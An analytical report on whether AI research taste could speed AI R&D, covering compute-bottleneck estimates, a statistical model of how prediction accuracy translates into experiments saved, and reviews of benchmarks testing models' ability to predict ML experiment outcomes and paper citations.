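Davidson's main evidence that smarter researchers matter is the same survey of eight people that AI 2027 used, so his note doesn't independently support a large effect. He treats smarter researchers as a reason to think labour can replace compute more easily, which raises ρ, whereas the AI Futures Project multiplies output by taste. A forecaster who did both could count the same improvement twice.

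In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure substitution between labour and compute at AI companies. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and they measured how much more compute per employee the companies used in response. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), at 2.58. Values below 1 imply a ceiling, while an elasticity this high implies that labour could easily replace compute.

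They then considered that research on bigger models might need bigger experiments. In this version the input is not compute but the number of experiments near the size of the largest models:

*E* = *x* × *K*_research / *K*_training

The factor *x* allows for learning from smaller runs. If a run a thousandth of the size is just as informative, *x* is 1,000. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would achieve nothing without more experiments.

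The data don't show which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI's final training runs took under a tenth of its R&D compute that year, which suggests a very different ratio, although the categories don't match exactly. The first estimate is fragile too, since it dropped to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way.

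Both versions measure labour by headcount and assume that its quality never varies, so neither estimates the value of better researchers. But *x* can capture one kind of taste, the ability to extrapolate from small runs. Whitfill and Wu note that a constant *x* makes no difference to whether progress accelerates, as when AI is no better than people at this. If better extrapolation by AI raised *x* by a factor of 3.25, a company would in effect have 3.25 times as many near-frontier experiments on the same chips. With σ at zero and plenty of labour, progress would speed up by the same factor, so this kind of judgment is worth most under the estimate least favourable to adding researchers.

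It is unclear whether research needs near-frontier experiments at all. Davidson argues that the number of these experiments has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. On the limited data it reviews, better software alone couldn't sustain an acceleration if experiments had to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but nobody has established that they must. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also treats experiment compute as only a possible bottleneck.

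### Taste that comes from experience

Taste may multiply the value of every experiment. But if researchers acquire taste by running experiments, as a commenter on AI Futures Project's model argued, a shortage of experiments could still limit their taste.

Sourbut argues that some general habits of good research, such as open-mindedness, carry over between fields, but that a sense of which experiments will be informative comes only from experience in the field. An untrained person has no instinct for which tests of a new material would be most useful. This taste also becomes outdated as the field advances, and people acquire it slowly. According to *Research Taste Exercises*, researchers get only a few pieces of feedback on their taste each year.

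A toy calculation shows how this could cap taste. Let *T* be taste and *N* the number of experiments a month, so that research advances at a speed of *T* × *N*. Suppose each experiment adds a fixed amount *a* to taste, while each unit of progress makes a fraction *b* of existing taste obsolete. Then

d*T*/d*t* = *aN* − *b*(*TN*)*T* = *N*(*a* − *bT*²)

Taste stops growing when *T* reaches √(*a*/*b*). A team that runs more experiments reaches this plateau sooner but doesn't raise it, because the number of experiments doesn't appear in the formula. To raise it, the team has to learn more from each experiment or develop intuitions that last longer.

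AI systems could learn much more than human researchers, because copies can share observations directly. Suppose each of a company's 1,000 researchers gets clear results on four ideas a year. Each person learns first-hand from four results, while an AI could learn from all 4,000. In the toy calculation, a thousandfold increase in *a* raises the plateau by a factor of about 32. The real gain would be smaller, since colleagues already tell each other about their results.

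Much of the material from which AI could learn research taste already exists. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out that AI research happens on computers, which record experiments exactly as researchers ran them, including failures that nobody would publish. Sourbut is more cautious about written records, because people usually learn more from doing research than from reading about it. He suggests that AI may also have to learn by doing, perhaps under expert supervision.

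Pooling a company's old records is a good argument that AI taste won't stop near the human level, but a weaker argument that taste can keep improving faster than experimental results accumulate, because the company can pool those records only once. After that, improvement depends on new results and on how much the AI learns from each.

### Research as hit and miss

Other sceptics doubt that any amount of experience would help an AI enough. *When Decades Become Days* observes that some staff at the big companies are notably better than others at picking successful experiments, but that even their choices are very hit-and-miss. Inference Magazine quotes Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, on one reason: changes that help at small scales can hurt at larger ones. Researchers have to guess from imperfect trend lines which ideas deserve more compute. Some of the world's most experienced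 people already make these decisions, and the magazine suspects that they may be right nearly as often as anyone could be.

That is a guess about headroom, like Kokotajlo and Lifland's thousandfold estimate. The experts' frequent mistakes are consistent with either view, because the results may be inherently unpredictable, or a person may see too few experiments to learn the patterns that predict them.

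Inference Magazine also concedes that predicting results is "immune to compute bottlenecks". It argues that an AI with superhuman intuition about which experiments to skip could dramatically raise research output without running more of them. The magazine's picture of scarce compute makes judgment more important. Douglas guessed that DeepMind's Gemini programme would go perhaps five times faster with ten times the compute, far above the 1.2x to 2x in Kokotajlo and Lifland's Twitter poll. If he is right, chips are very valuable for experiments, and AI researchers that use up some of those chips are worth running only if they have better ideas. The magazine argues that a company should run no copies at all if their ideas only equalled the best human's.

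Laboratories can also make progress without much foresight by running smaller experiments. *When Decades Become Days* illustrates how AI 2027's largest speedup might come from four factors: choices that are 10 times better, 5 times as much learned from each experiment, twice as many useful experiments because bugs no longer waste half of them, and 25 times less compute for each one. Together these multiply to 2,500. The numbers are invented, but the last three factors alone still give 250, so progress might depend little on choosing well. A laboratory that can't tell which of 25 ideas will work could test all 25 at a twenty-fifth of the usual size.

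This works only if small runs reveal what will happen in large ones, the problem Douglas described. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, identifies the same issue as a crux of the debate about rapid software progress. Smaller experiments therefore still require judgment, but the task becomes predicting a large run from a small one instead of predicting a result without any experiment. That should be easier, and it is closer to what researchers do when they decide whether to promote an idea.

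### What a test of judgment should find

These views predict different results for tests in which AI systems or people choose experiments. The models with no term for taste make no prediction about those results.

| View | Expected result | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Taste multiplies the value of experiments | On equal compute, the better judge keeps its proportional lead when both sides have abundant labour | The lead vanishes once both sides have plenty of time to think and code |
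| Better judgment is extra labour | The lead shrinks as both sides get more labour | The lead stays about as large |
| Taste comes from experience | Records of recent experiments improve a model's choices, and its accuracy falls in unfamiliar areas | A model chooses equally well in a new area without any records |
| Results are mostly unpredictable | Experts and stronger models level off at similar, modest accuracy | Accuracy keeps rising well past the experts' |

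An examiner can separate the first two views only by varying the amount of labour while holding compute fixed. In the worked example, two teams have 100 units of labour each, and one has 3.25 times the taste of the other. They would make almost equal progress if taste were a form of labour, but the better team would make 3.25 times as much if taste multiplied the value of experiments. A test in which a model only picks the better of two ideas can't detect this difference, because it measures how often the model is right, not how much research its choices make possible.

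Such a test can still provide evidence about the other two views, particularly if the examiner compares models of increasing strength with experts on the same questions. A low score from one model wouldn't show that results are unpredictable, since a stronger model or one with better records might do well. If models steadily improved past the experts, that would be hard to reconcile with Inference Magazine's suspicion that people are already near the limit.

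## How many experiments a prediction of given accuracy saves

The number of training runs a laboratory could skip depends on the accuracy of the predictions, how many ideas the laboratory has, how much they differ in value and how it would otherwise have chosen among them. A score of 64% on pairs of ideas therefore isn't enough to calculate that number. A simple statistical model uses the other factors to convert accuracy into runs saved.

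### One run chosen from many

Suppose a lab has *n* ideas and enough compute to run one. The gains from the ideas follow a normal distribution, so most are close to average and a few are much better or worse. A judge, human or AI, scores every idea, and the scores correlate with the true gains at ρ. The lab runs the idea with the highest score.

If the lab could run all *n* ideas, the best would on average lie some number of standard deviations above the average idea. This number, E[max of *n*], is about 1.77 for 16 ideas. The judge's favourite lies on average

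ρ × E[max of *n*]

standard deviations above the average idea. This follows from a result by the statisticians David and Galambos, which *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) restates. The favourite falls short of the best idea because a top score is partly a sign of quality and partly a sign that the judge has overrated the idea. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, use the same model to estimate what their predictors' favourites would be worth.

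The judge's one pick replaces as many experiments as the lab would have to run on randomly chosen ideas for the best of those ideas to do equally well.

### From pairwise accuracy to correlation

Many tests report pairwise accuracy *p* instead of a correlation. The conversion is

ρ = sin(π(*p* − 1/2))

*Robust Estimation of Realized Correlation* (2023) gives a geometric proof. Across pairs of ideas, the gap in scores and the gap in gains also have a correlation of ρ, and the judge picks correctly when both gaps have the same sign. A correlation of ρ can be represented by two lines that meet at an angle whose cosine is ρ. The share of pairs whose gaps differ in sign is that angle divided by 180°. A judge with 64% accuracy is wrong 36% of the time, so the angle is 64.8° and ρ is 0.43.

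The conversion is exact if scores and gains are jointly normal, and *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) gives the same condition. Under that condition, Spearman's rank correlation equals (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2), according to *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (2009). Spearman's correlation and ρ then never differ by more than 0.02, so a reported Spearman correlation can be used in place of ρ.

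### What one pick is worth

The table applies these formulas to pools of 16 and 1,000 ideas. The figures are this report's own calculations from the selection model, not measurements from any study.

| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation ρ | Average gain of the top pick from 16, in standard deviations | Random runs replaced, pool of 16 | Random runs replaced, pool of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
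| 60% | 0.31 | 0.55 | about 2 | about 4 |
| 64% | 0.43 | 0.75 | 2 to 3 | 7 to 8 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 1.04 | about 4 | about 22 |
| 75% | 0.70 | 1.24 | 5 to 6 | about 53 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 1.43 | about 8 | about 140 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.68 | 13 to 14 | about 580 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.77 | 16 | 1,000 |

A model trained for the task has reached about 64% accuracy in choosing between published ideas. The best predictor in the study by Bansal and colleagues had an R² of 0.49, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.7. With 16 ideas, a predictor with 64% accuracy would replace two to three random runs, and one with a correlation of 0.7 would replace five to six. Improvements save more runs when accuracy is already high, particularly with a large pool of ideas, where going from 80% to 90% saves far more runs than going from 60% to 70%.

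These figures are averages, and a single pick is risky. When a judge with 64% accuracy picks the best of 16 ideas, its pick turns out worse than the average idea about one time in five. For a judge with ρ = 0.7, this happens about one time in sixteen.

Prediction saves fewer experiments per run when a lab can do several runs. Suppose the lab runs the judge's top three of 16 ideas and keeps the best, so the judge only has to get the best idea into the top three. At ρ = 0.7, the three runs do about as well as 11 or 12 random ones, so each replaces about four, compared with five to six when the lab runs only the top pick. At 64% accuracy, the three runs do about as well as seven random ones.

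Laboratories already choose experiments with some skill, so an AI that replaces their current judges saves fewer runs than one that replaces random choice. Suppose a company's researchers rank ideas with a correlation of 0.5 and an AI achieves 0.7. Running the researchers' top two ideas out of 16 would do slightly better than running only the AI's top-ranked idea. The AI would therefore save the company about half its runs, compared with more than four fifths if the company chose at random. To apply the table to a forecast, one needs to know the accuracy of both the AI and the people it would replace.

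### The limit of ranking

At ρ = 0.7, how many candidates would a lab need for one run to be worth the best of 1,000 random ones? Chen and Tyler (1999) give an approximation for large pools:

E[max of *n*] ≈ Φ⁻¹(0.5264^(1/*n*))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, which converts a percentile into standard deviations. For *n* = 1,000, the formula gives 3.22. The judge's favourite has only 0.7 of the best idea's advantage over the average, so for the favourite to reach 3.22 standard deviations above the average, the best idea in the pool has to be 3.22/0.7, or 4.60, above it. That requires a pool of about 300,000 candidates.

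At this accuracy, each further tenfold saving requires a pool roughly a hundred times as large. Better accuracy helps far more than a bigger pool. A judge with ρ = 0.9 would need about 3,700 candidates to make one run worth 1,000, while a judge with 64% accuracy would need about 30 trillion. The candidates also have to be independent. An AI could write 300,000 proposals, but if most were variations on a few hundred themes, the pool would save far fewer experiments than 300,000 independent proposals would.

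Kokotajlo and Lifland claim that AI could become 1,000 times better than top humans at selecting experiments, but this figure can't be read as the number of runs saved. They measure research progress instead of runs replaced, and their baseline is a top researcher instead of random choice. Their "experiment selection" also includes thinking of ideas and interpreting results.

In the selection model, progress grows much more slowly than the number of runs replaced. The best of 1,000 ideas is less than twice as far above the average as the best of 16. If a top researcher's ratings of ideas have a correlation of 0.5 with their actual value, a perfect judge's picks from the same list would be only twice as far above the average as the researcher's. That means twice the progress if the average idea neither helps nor harms. The ratio could be much larger if the average idea did harm, because the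 researcher's picks might then produce almost no net progress. Unless the average idea does harm, almost all of a thousandfold advantage over the researcher would have to come from something other than ranking a given list, such as better ideas.

### Better proposals

The average gain from running the judge's favourite is

μ + ρ × σ × E[max of *n*]

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the gains from the ideas in the pool. A better ranker raises ρ, which can't exceed 1, while a better proposer raises μ or σ, which the formula doesn't cap. If every idea's gain rises by one unit, so does the gain from the idea ranked first, even if the ranking is random.

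Bansal and colleagues asked three language models for changes that would improve small machine learning systems, and the results give some idea of how much proposers differ. Ideas from Claude Fable 5.1 improved the score 88% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-6 Astra and 52% for Kimi K3. If each model's gains were normally distributed, these shares would put Fable's average gain 1.18 standard deviations above zero and Kimi's only 0.05.

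If gains from the two models' ideas were equally spread out, switching from Kimi to Fable would therefore raise the average gain by about 1.1 standard deviations. A judge choosing from 16 of Kimi's ideas would need about 72% pairwise accuracy to match that increase. The comparison is rough because the shares don't measure the size of the improvements, and each model implemented its own ideas. But in a separate check, most ideas scored nearly the same whichever of two models implemented them.

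The proposals may still be limited in novelty. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model compare 540 submissions by AI researchers in TasteVal with the published literature and classify a submission as "invented" if at least one structural component didn't appear there. None of the submissions qualified, and neither did any of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs. The AI researchers tuned known recipes, combined known methods or, less often, modified a known method.

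The human experts didn't invent any new methods either. Of their official submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified one. The tasks allowed only 40 hours on a single chip, which may be too little for a new method to succeed. The result therefore doesn't show that AI systems propose worse ideas than people. The pools of ideas in such tests consist almost entirely of recombined existing work, so even a perfect ranking couldn't find anything more original.

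### When gains are not so well behaved

Breakthroughs are unlikely if gains follow a normal distribution, but if gains have a heavy tail, a few ideas are worth far more than the rest. In *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the largest of 10,000 draws averages 3.85 for a standard normal distribution and 49.7 for a log-normal one. The log-normal distribution has a higher mean and a larger spread, but its largest draw is still about 22 standard deviations above its mean, compared with 3.85 for the normal.

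Heavy tails make each good pick worth more, but they don't greatly change how many random runs it replaces. With log-normal gains, 16 ideas and a correlation of 0.7 between the scores and the logarithms of the gains, one pick replaces about seven random runs instead of five to six, but it captures only about 60% of the best idea's advantage over the average instead of 70%. The conversion from pairwise accuracy still works, because taking logarithms doesn't change which of two ideas is better.

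A judge often misses the best candidate. According to simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the correlation ρ between the judge's predictions and the true results has to be about 0.83 for its top pick out of 16 candidates to have an even chance of being the best. With 100 candidates, ρ has to be 0.91. If most progress comes from rare breakthroughs, a lab should use some of the experiments it saves to test more of the shortlist.

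A judge's accuracy falls when all the candidates are good, because ranking ideas that experienced researchers have already filtered is much harder than telling a sensible idea from a bad one. Suppose a judge's scores equal the true gains plus random error with a fixed spread, and ρ is 0.7. If the true gains were only half as spread out, the same judge's correlation would drop to 0.44 and its pairwise accuracy to about 64%. The judge's top pick from 16 candidates would then replace two to three random runs instead of five to six. Each standard deviation of true gain would also be half as large, so the actual gain from the pick would fall by more than two thirds.

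Bansal and colleagues asked equally often for ideas that would improve the score and ideas that would worsen it, to cover outcomes in both directions. The harmful ideas were supposed to be plausible, but the pool is probably still more varied than a good team's shortlist and so easier to rank, which is a reason to discount the 0.7.

Noise in the experiments has the opposite effect. A judge can't predict luck, so its measured correlation understates how well it predicts an idea's true value. Noise also makes running experiments less useful, because the idea that scores best may only have been lucky. If real differences account for 80% of the variation in results, a measured correlation of 0.7 corresponds to a true one of 0.78, and taking the judge's top pick from 16 ideas replaces running about ten random ideas once each. The adjustment for Bansal and colleagues' result is unknown, because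 they ran each idea only once.

### Several rounds of learning

A lab chooses which experiment to run in every research cycle. If the pool is equally good each time, one chosen run replaces the same number of random runs each round, so the savings add up. Choosing saves compute but not necessarily time, because with enough chips the lab could run six random experiments at once in the time it takes to run one. With only one chip, it would save time too.

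Results from earlier rounds can also improve later predictions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, gave a language model records of past experiments from the same research setting. Across five settings, its average rank correlation on new experiments rose from 0.506 to 0.774. In the selection model, that improvement would make one pick from 16 candidates worth seven or eight random runs, up from three or four. But a lab that uses predictions to skip most of its runs collects fewer records to learn from.

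Repeated rounds also let a mediocre judge pick good ideas it missed earlier. In another test, Wang and colleagues gave their selectors 16 new candidates in each of eight rounds and let them run three per round from all the candidates still available. The best gain found by the end was 15.8% higher when selectors started with records from the same setting, a modest improvement for what is probably a large increase in accuracy. When a lab can return to ideas it passed over, better ranking mainly helps it find the good ones sooner.

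The selection model also leaves out the value of learning from a surprising result. Suppose a judge predicts with certainty that idea A will gain 1 point, and predicts that idea B will gain 0.8 points with a standard deviation of 1. The lab can adopt only one of them. Under the model, the lab would run A because it has the higher predicted gain. But the lab already knows what A will gain, so it can test B instead and adopt whichever is better. That strategy gains 1.31 points on average instead of 1. Jaffe and Sherburn similarly argue that accurate predictions leave more compute for experiments whose outcomes are uncertain.

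A judge that knows which of its predictions are unreliable is therefore worth more than the table shows. If a lab always runs the ideas a judge rates highest, and those are mostly safe ones, it rarely sees a result that would correct the judge, so the table overstates that judge's value. Wang and colleagues do not resolve how a lab should balance immediate improvement against gaining knowledge for later decisions.

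## Choosing the better of two published ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si et al., 2025) compared a language model with human experts on a retrospective test. Given descriptions of two methods from published papers, without their scores, they had to pick the one that had done better on a set of benchmarks. After training on older papers, the model picked the better method in 77% of pairs from newer ones. On a harder set of 45 pairs, it scored 64.4%, against 48.9% for the experts.

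### From results tables to questions

Wen and colleagues started with papers from leading conferences on language, vision, robotics and machine learning. They used a language model to extract each paper's goal, methods and scores, then told it to summarise every method without the results. Papers tend to describe competing methods briefly and sometimes unfairly, so the model summarised each competing method from the paper that introduced it.

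The researchers paired methods only within a single paper, because two papers may use different settings. The correct answer was the method that did better on more benchmarks, such as four out of five. They dropped ties and any pair with fewer than three benchmarks, which left 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair included at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, the training data cutoff of their main model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

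The extraction made mistakes, such as treating a high score as good on a measure where lower is better. So sixteen students checked the test set against the original papers and earned a bonus for catching each other's errors. The share of labels they found to be wrong fell from 11% in the first round of cross-checking to 2.5% in the fourth.

### Training on past results

The system combines a search tool with a version of GPT-4.1 trained for the task. At least one idea in each pair is new, so the tool can't look up a direct comparison and instead searches for similar methods or earlier work on parts of the new idea. It uses only papers from before June 2024. A model summarises the full text of each relevant paper, focusing on the question. On 600 test pairs, GPT-4.1 without the task training scored 42.0% with no papers, 38.8% with abstracts and 53.0% with full-text summaries. Wen and colleagues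 found that abstracts alone biased its answers towards older ideas.

Training on the 6,000 past pairs made a much bigger difference, raising accuracy from about 51% to 77%, but only when the model learned to give the answer directly. When the researchers trained it to write out its reasoning first, using reasoning that GPT-4.1 had produced itself, accuracy stayed at about 48%. They suspect that much of this reasoning was unsound even where it led to the right answer. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo improved only from 45.0% to 53.7% on the same pairs, perhaps because it reasons less well and knows less about recent research.

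Off-the-shelf models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, stayed near 50% even with the search tool, and Wen and colleagues conclude that these models did no better than guessing. That may be slightly too harsh, because they asked every question twice, with the order of the ideas swapped, and marked the pair wrong if the two answers disagreed. A judge who flipped a coin each time would score only 25% under this rule. A model that contradicted itself on a fifth of the pairs and got 64% of the rest right would score 51%, so a score near 50% doesn't rule out some skill. The rule also makes the trained models' scores slightly lower than they would be if a coin flip settled contradictions.

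Newer models have since beaten chance on other tasks without special training. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), for example, Claude Opus 5 saw the first fifth of each training run and correctly ordered 73% to 77% of pairs of runs that differed in their cooldown, the last phase of training.

### Forty-five questions for experts

To compare with human judgment, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), five for each of five topics, such as reasoning and AI agents. About two thirds had published on their topic, and they spent an average of nine minutes on each pair. The majority vote of each group of five was right on 48.9% of the pairs. Counting only the best researcher on each topic raises this to 60.0%, but that overstates their accuracy because they were picked using their answers to the same questions.

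The system got 29 of the 45 pairs right and the experts got 22. If the two were equally good and their errors were unrelated, a gap of at least seven pairs in either direction would occur about one time in six. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the system beats experts. Its 77% accuracy on 1,585 pairs is much stronger evidence that it beats guessing.

The experts also agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance. Each matched the majority of their group of five 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues liken to the agreement between reviewers at a large conference. Five people flipping coins would each match their group's majority 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards it. Taking a majority vote can't improve accuracy much when the individual opinions are close to random.

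Researchers at an AI company may still choose their own experiments better than chance, because they know their models and data and have seen how similar ideas turned out recently. A summary of someone else's method gives them much less information.

Wen and colleagues also ran a separate test on unpublished ideas, in which their system's accuracy was 63.6%. They took 35 ideas for new ways of prompting language models from an earlier study. An AI agent had written about half of the ideas and NLP researchers the rest, and researchers had then spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with the baseline it was supposed to beat and dropped ties, which left 33 pairs, and the system got 21 of them right.

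With so few pairs, the 95% interval is about 47% to 78%, which includes the 50% expected by chance. The score also depends on how many of the new ideas worked, which the paper doesn't report. If two thirds of them had failed, a judge who always chose the baseline would have done slightly better than the system.

### Smaller models and single benchmarks

A majority vote over several benchmarks hides cases where one method does better on one benchmark and its competitor does better on another. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) instead compares two ideas on one benchmark at a time. Its dataset contains 11,488 pairs, 869 of them kept for testing, built from the leaderboards of Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark results. A language model removed results, names and dates from the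 descriptions, and the researchers checked the test set by hand.

They trained models with 8 billion parameters, much smaller than frontier models. The table gives results for one of these, Qwen3-8B, and for GPT-5, which was not trained for the task. A pair counts as correct only if the model chooses the same winner in both orders of presentation.

| Model | NLP leaderboards | Leaderboards in other fields | Test set from Wen and colleagues |
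|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, with reasoning | 25.3% | 12.6% | 20.1% |
| Trained to answer directly | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Trained on examples of reasoning | 37.5% | 29.3% | not reported |
| Examples of reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5, untrained, high reasoning effort | 61.1% | 46.0% | not reported |

In reinforcement learning, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This raised the score of the model that had learned from examples of reasoning by 34 percentage points. Reinforcement learning still did worse than direct training on the NLP leaderboards, but better on unfamiliar material.

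The model's reasoning may not explain its performance. When Mule and colleagues skipped the examples and went straight to reinforcement learning, the model stopped reasoning partway through training and still reached 72.7%. The version in the table tended to shorten its reasoning during training and often justified its choice by calling one idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates.

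The paper also tests whether the models relied on superficial cues, such as the order of the two ideas or the length of their descriptions. The trained models chose the same winner for more than 85% of pairs when the order was swapped, so position had little effect. The directly trained model was right on 78.5% of pairs when the winner had the longer description and on 75.8% when it had the shorter one. One of the reinforcement learning models had a larger gap, with 77.4% and 64.7% respectively.

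Recency had a bigger effect. The directly trained model got 84.9% right when the newer idea won, 69.7% when the older one won and 65.4% when both came from the same year. Newer ideas won 72% of the test pairs from different years, so a judge who always chose the newer idea and guessed on same-year pairs would score about 67%, more than GPT-5. The 65.4% on same-year pairs is a better measure of the model's judgment than the headline 77.1%, because the model can't use the ideas' ages to choose between them.

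Wen and colleagues report that their own system is less sensitive to recency. They also added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, which had little effect. They then had a language model suggest other cues the system might be using, and 289 were suitable for testing. Accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the cue pointed to the winner and 68.5% where it didn't. One of the largest drops, from 80.6% to 62.0%, was for a cue based on whether an idea was tailored to a specific task. The system therefore has some bias towards specialised methods, but it still beats chance when that bias favours the losing idea.

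### Citations as the target

Some tests of research taste use citations instead of benchmark scores, assuming that other researchers cite work that helps them. These tests measure problem selection to some extent, while tests with a fixed goal leave it out.

*TastyBench* (December 2025) ranks 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they gained citations over 15 months. It gave models short descriptions of two papers at a time, without results, and combined their choices into a ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly, whether the prompt asked which project to pursue or which would gain citations faster. Longer summaries didn't help much. Even when Gemini read the full introductions and methods sections, which often discuss results, its ranking had a correlation of only 0.525 with the citation ranking. The paper concludes that frontier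 models don't have superhuman research taste. But it didn't test any people, so the low scores may only show that citation rates are hard to predict.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) got much higher scores in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They made 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other, and trained models to identify the more cited paper. Their best model reached 82.7%, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without this training and did better than the trained model on computer science papers.

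The higher scores partly reflect an easier test. Tong and colleagues showed their models titles and abstracts, which usually include the main result. They also selected pairs with clearly different citation counts, while *TastyBench* ranks papers from one narrow area, all with at least 20 citations. Recognising that a finished paper will be influential is useful but saves no compute, because somebody has already run the experiments.

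Citations also measure attention. A famous author gets more readers, and a group with more compute can produce results that others have to mention. Papers in a crowded area gain citations faster because more people are writing about it. A method may be cited often because later papers use it as the standard baseline to beat, while a better method in an unfashionable area goes unnoticed for years. The model that Tong and colleagues trained on citations also predicted which of two papers would get more online attention, with 86.3% accuracy. They take this as a sign that its judgment transfers to other measures, but a model that had mainly learned what attracts attention would produce the same result.

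They tried to rule out some of these explanations by matching papers on author, institution and topic. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, so prestige and subject can't account for all the gain. But matching can't separate a paper's usefulness from its appeal, because both affect how often people cite it.

In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a model a frozen collection of older papers and no internet access, then ask which of four new NLP papers will get the most citations. Letting models search the collection and run calculations raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Citations were counted less than a year after publication, which favours papers that attract immediate interest. Models did worse at predicting how conferences had classified papers, from ordinary acceptance to best paper. The best model scored 33.6% on new papers, compared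 with 25% for guessing among the four options.

Later papers can also be used to test whether a proposed idea was good. In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) had a model propose 200 ideas, half of them after searching literature from before June 2023. Jiang scored each idea by the citations and publication venue of the most successful later paper that resembled it, or gave it zero if no paper was similar enough. Ideas that followed a literature search scored 2.5 times as high as the others on average, while a language model judge rated both groups about equally.

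Among the ideas based on a search, those that the judge considered more novel tended to score lower (correlation −0.29). Jiang takes this as evidence that language models overvalue ideas that only sound new. However, the scoring method would probably produce some of this correlation anyway, because an unusual idea is less likely to resemble a later paper, even if it would have worked. Jiang acknowledges this bias towards conventional ideas and notes that an unmatched idea may be one that nobody has tried yet.

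### Papers the model may have read

Wen and colleagues guard against memorised results by applying the June 2024 cut-off to both the new ideas and the search tool. Their unpublished ideas are an even better safeguard, but they have only 33 pairs of these.

Remembered results are a bigger risk in the leaderboard test, because Mule and colleagues spread ideas from every period across the training and test sets, and Qwen3's cut-off date isn't public. They argue that untrained models would have done better if they remembered the results. But training can teach a model to use knowledge it otherwise wouldn't, which could include remembered scores. A small test on ideas from 2025 is more informative. One of the models trained with reinforcement learning got 30 of 52 pairs right and GPT-5 got 25, so the trained model still leads, but its accuracy falls to 58%.

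In the citation studies, Tong and colleagues tested their model on papers from 2025, after its citation training data ended, and accuracy held up at 83.1%. Training also improved results on papers that appeared after the underlying models were released, so the models can't have read them. Ye and colleagues compared award predictions for older and newer papers. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 47.2% on the older papers to 29.5% on the newer ones, which is consistent with memorizing past awards, but seven of the eleven models did better on the newer papers. The two sets may differ in difficulty, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of memory.

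The knowledge of Jiang's idea generator ran to December 2023, six months past the cut-off, so its training data may have included some of the papers it was credited with anticipating. This alone doesn't explain why the ideas based on a literature search did better, because the same model produced both groups.

### Failures that never became papers

In a pair from a published paper, the losing method is often an established baseline that worked well elsewhere. In the training data that Mule and colleagues used, the newer idea won about three times as often as the older one. In a laboratory, the current method is usually already good and most proposed changes won't improve it, so a model trained on published pairs could be too optimistic about new proposals.

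The 33 unpublished pairs are the only direct attempt in these studies to include ideas whether or not they worked. *TastyBench* acknowledges that its papers are all successes and that it probably doesn't measure whether a model can recognise an idea that will fail. Leaderboards include some weak methods, but only published ones.

### Close results

A judge is more accurate when the test leaves out pairs with similar scores. Mule and colleagues used only pairs whose scores differed by roughly one, two or three standard deviations of the results on their leaderboard. Their directly trained model got 71% right in the closest group and 86% in the next. If leaderboard scores followed a normal distribution, both figures would correspond to about 71% accuracy on randomly chosen pairs. Accuracy on random pairs is the right figure for estimating how many experiments a judge would save.

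Wen and colleagues removed ties but kept narrow wins, so their test is less selective. They decide the better method by majority vote over at least three benchmarks, which makes a lucky result less likely to determine the answer but ignores the size of each win. A method that gains a tenth of a point on two benchmarks and loses ten points on a third still counts as better. The system could therefore score well on pairs where the choice hardly matters, or get credit for choosing a method when most laboratories would prefer the other one.

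### Who tuned the winning method

Researchers have more reason to tune their own method than the one they hope to beat. They may try twenty settings for their own and run the competitor with its defaults. The results then reflect effort as well as the quality of the idea, and a judge can score well by recognising which description is of the researchers' own method.

Pairing methods within a paper keeps the benchmarks and much of the set-up the same, but it doesn't equalise tuning. The students who checked the test set for Wen and colleagues removed plainly unfair comparisons, such as those with a baseline included only to show the lowest plausible score. Summarising competitors from their original papers also made it harder to spot a paper's own method from a one-sided description. The recency check suggests that the system wasn't just favouring the paper's own method, which is usually the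 newer of the pair, because it did about as well when the newer method lost. None of these measures corrects a result that equal tuning would have reversed.

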